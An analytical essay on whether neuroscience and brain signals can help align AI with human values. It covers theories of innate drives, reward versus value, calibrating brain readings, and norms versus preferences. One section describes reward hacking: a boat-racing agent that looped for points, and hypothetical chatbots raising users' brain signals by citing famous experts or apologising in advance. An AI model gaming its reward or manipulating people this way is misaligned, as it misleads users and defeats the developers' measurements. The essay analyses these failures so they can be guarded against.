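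The theory has to explain how a fixed circuit can respond to ideas that didn't exist when it evolved. A researcher may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a famous scientist, but no innate circuit encodes the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. For example, a baby might laugh when tickled because an innate circuit detects a hint of danger in a safe situation. As she grows up, an assessor learns which other situations produce the same reaction, and eventually these can include hearing a joke about tax returns.

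Some evidence supports parts of this theory. Researchers have found circuits involved in laughter-like responses in tickled rats. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even a small brain uses many training signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note matched a tutor's song better or worse than expected. But Marblestone acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out the biology or the algorithms, and that testing the theory would probably take years and very large brain-mapping projects.

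Byrnes wants to identify the innate drives behind human kindness and cooperation, edit them, and build them into AI systems with brain-like designs. The drives need editing because an AI with an exact copy of our hunger would want food for itself and wouldn't necessarily care whether we were hungry. Marblestone notes that the proposal also depends on future AI being built like a brain. If language models can become generally intelligent without such a design, Byrnes's model has much less to offer AI safety.

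Knowing which rewards trained a person's brain would help explain that person's values, but it wouldn't show an AI system what they are. Suppose a man gives anonymously to a hospital. Perhaps he became generous because approval felt good when he was a child, but he now values patients getting treated. He would be annoyed if an AI system arranged applause for him instead of sending the money.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning often confuses reward with value. He gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. He calculates the value of an outcome as

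value = its own reward + the difference it makes to other things the person values.

Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, the vaccine reduces her risk from 30% to 10%, and the injection itself is worth −0.5. The lower risk is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the vaccination is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A system that modeled her as enjoying vaccinations would keep booking them even if flu disappeared. A brain scan showing a value of 1.5 could lead to the same mistake, because it wouldn't show that the value depends on her risk of flu.

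Knowing her reasons would also help the system with situations she has never faced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man. He infers this from things that almost everyone values, such as health. Researchers using brain signals alone would have to show the cousin a scorpion to find out, and then repeat the test for a snake and anything else that might get into his bedroom.

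### Is it just a technical problem?

*Neuroscience and Alignment*, a post on an internet forum, makes the more ambitious argument that neuroscience turns value alignment, the task of giving AI systems human values, into a technical problem that needs little philosophy. According to the post, the human brain already has human values, so researchers can study how it produces them and copy the mechanism. If a few separate mechanisms produce our values, the post argues, neuroscientists can look for them. If it takes the whole brain, then training a chatbot on human ratings will leave out something essential, and neuroscience is needed even more.

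One reply compares the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle, which fits its hole because the hole shaped it. Our moral reasoning developed under pressures such as social life and limited brainpower. If an engineer moved it into a brain hundreds of times larger, it might no longer produce values we would recognize. The post's defender answered that most people's wish not to kill their friends and family would probably survive the move, and that finding which conditions keep values stable is a technical and perhaps hard question.

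Another reply, which is harder to answer, is that researchers have to decide what counts as a human value before they can find it in the brain. The man who gives to the hospital wants to help patients, likes approval, and perhaps holds a principle that he often fails to live up to. Neuroscientists might eventually find the mechanisms behind all three, but someone would still have to decide which of them an AI should follow. That decision requires the same kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found can't be derived from behaviour. The dilemma is also incomplete, because an AI system could treat people well in most situations without containing every mechanism that makes humans moral.

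### Pooling readings from different sessions

Even if developers agreed on a signal, they would have to combine readings from many sessions. Standardizing each session separately can put outputs in the wrong order, as with the poor and excellent chatbot answers. If outputs are worth 2 and 4 to someone in one session, and 8 and 10 in another, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the pooled data rank the output worth 4 above the one worth 8.

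Developers could reduce this problem by including the same two anchor items in every session. In the table, the anchors are worth 0 and 20. They produce readings of 20 and 120 in the first session and 10 and 50 in the second, when the signal is weaker.

| Session | Worth of output | Raw reading | Standardized | Position between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 30 | −1 | 0.1 |
| First | 4 | 40 | +1 | 0.2 |
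| Second | 8 | 26 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | +1 | 0.5 |

The raw readings also give the wrong order, but their positions between the anchors give the right one. Developers only need to know that the anchors' worth stays the same, not what it is.

That condition is hard to meet, because a biscuit is worth less after lunch than before it. If the better anchor's value had fallen from 20 to 10 by the second session, its reading would have been 30, and the outputs worth 8 and 10 would have seemed twice as good as they were. Divisive normalization also predicts that the signal rises with value along a curve, which two anchors can't correct. The method can put one person's sessions on the same scale, but it can't show which of two people cares more, because an anchor can matter more to one of them than to the other.

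### Learning to produce the signal

A system that gets a reward whenever a brain signal rises will learn to do whatever raises the signal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that was trained to play a boat-racing game for points. It learned to score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the race.

Choosing answers by their predicted brain signal can select mostly for error, even if the system never tries to influence anyone. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted signal, where each prediction is the answer's worth plus an unrelated error. If both follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for worth and 3 for error, the chosen answer will score about 10 points above average. On average, only about 1 of those points will come from worth, and the rest will come from error.

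A system could also raise the signal by changing how people see its answers. The wine experiments suggest that saying an answer came from a famous expert might raise the signal without improving the answer. If the signal follows reward prediction error, the system could also raise it by lowering people's expectations. For example, it might learn to apologize in advance for good answers so that they seemed better than expected.

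Sarma and colleagues compare this kind of failure, which AI researchers call reward hacking, to addiction. In existing tests, researchers put a program in a simple simulated world and check whether it does the intended task or exploits a flaw in its reward. Sarma and colleagues propose extending these tests to simulated animals, to see which kinds of nervous system are most prone to addictive behaviour and whether extra components could protect them. But passing such a test wouldn't show that a chatbot could safely learn from a real person's brain.

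Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as a system pushing someone into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. This fits the ordinary sense of the word, but developers would need to know her reward function already to apply it. Donoso's equation includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The penalty would limit how much a chatbot could change, though a small change might be enough to make it flatter people.

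Developers could also judge the system by something it isn't rewarded for. For example, they might ask people a week after receiving an answer, once those people have checked it, whether it helped. If brain signals kept rising during training while these later judgements got worse, developers would have good reason to stop. But if they trained the system on the later judgements too, they would need another independent check.

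### Norms instead of preferences

Most of these proposals treat learning human values as finding out what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found the same approach in much of the research on AI alignment. It reports that of the 94 papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

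These percentages probably overstate how common the approach is. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, at least three of them about training AI on human feedback, and looked for work up to 2024 that cited them. Such work is likely to use preferences. They also scored the papers themselves, and any two readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, the figures are high enough to suggest that many researchers take the link between preferences and values for granted. If these researchers replaced people's ratings with brain signals, they would measure preferences differently but still wouldn't have to defend that link.

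In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued against this "preferentist" approach. They proposed that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Suppose a patient with a cold asks a medical chatbot for antibiotics, and her brain responds strongly to the prospect of getting them. A chatbot trained on that signal might encourage her. One that followed the norms of good medicine would explain that antibiotics don't work on colds, even if that disappointed her.

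Norms also help when people want different things. If one neighbour wants to play loud music at midnight and another wants to sleep, comparing their brain signals would require a common scale, which nobody has. The neighbours can set quiet hours without such a scale, discuss the reasons for the rule, make an exception for New Year's Eve, and change the rule if it turns out to be unfair.

A defender of preferences could say that people accept a norm only because they prefer living under it, so following norms is the same approach with better-chosen preferences. That is partly right, but a norm can bind someone even when she would rather ignore it, and she can give reasons for it that others can challenge. A more serious worry is that people disagree about norms too, and those with the most power often set them. Many societies once accepted slavery, and an AI system that followed their norms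 would have helped to enforce it. Brain signals wouldn't have been a reliable safeguard, because a slave owner's brain could have responded strongly to the profits.
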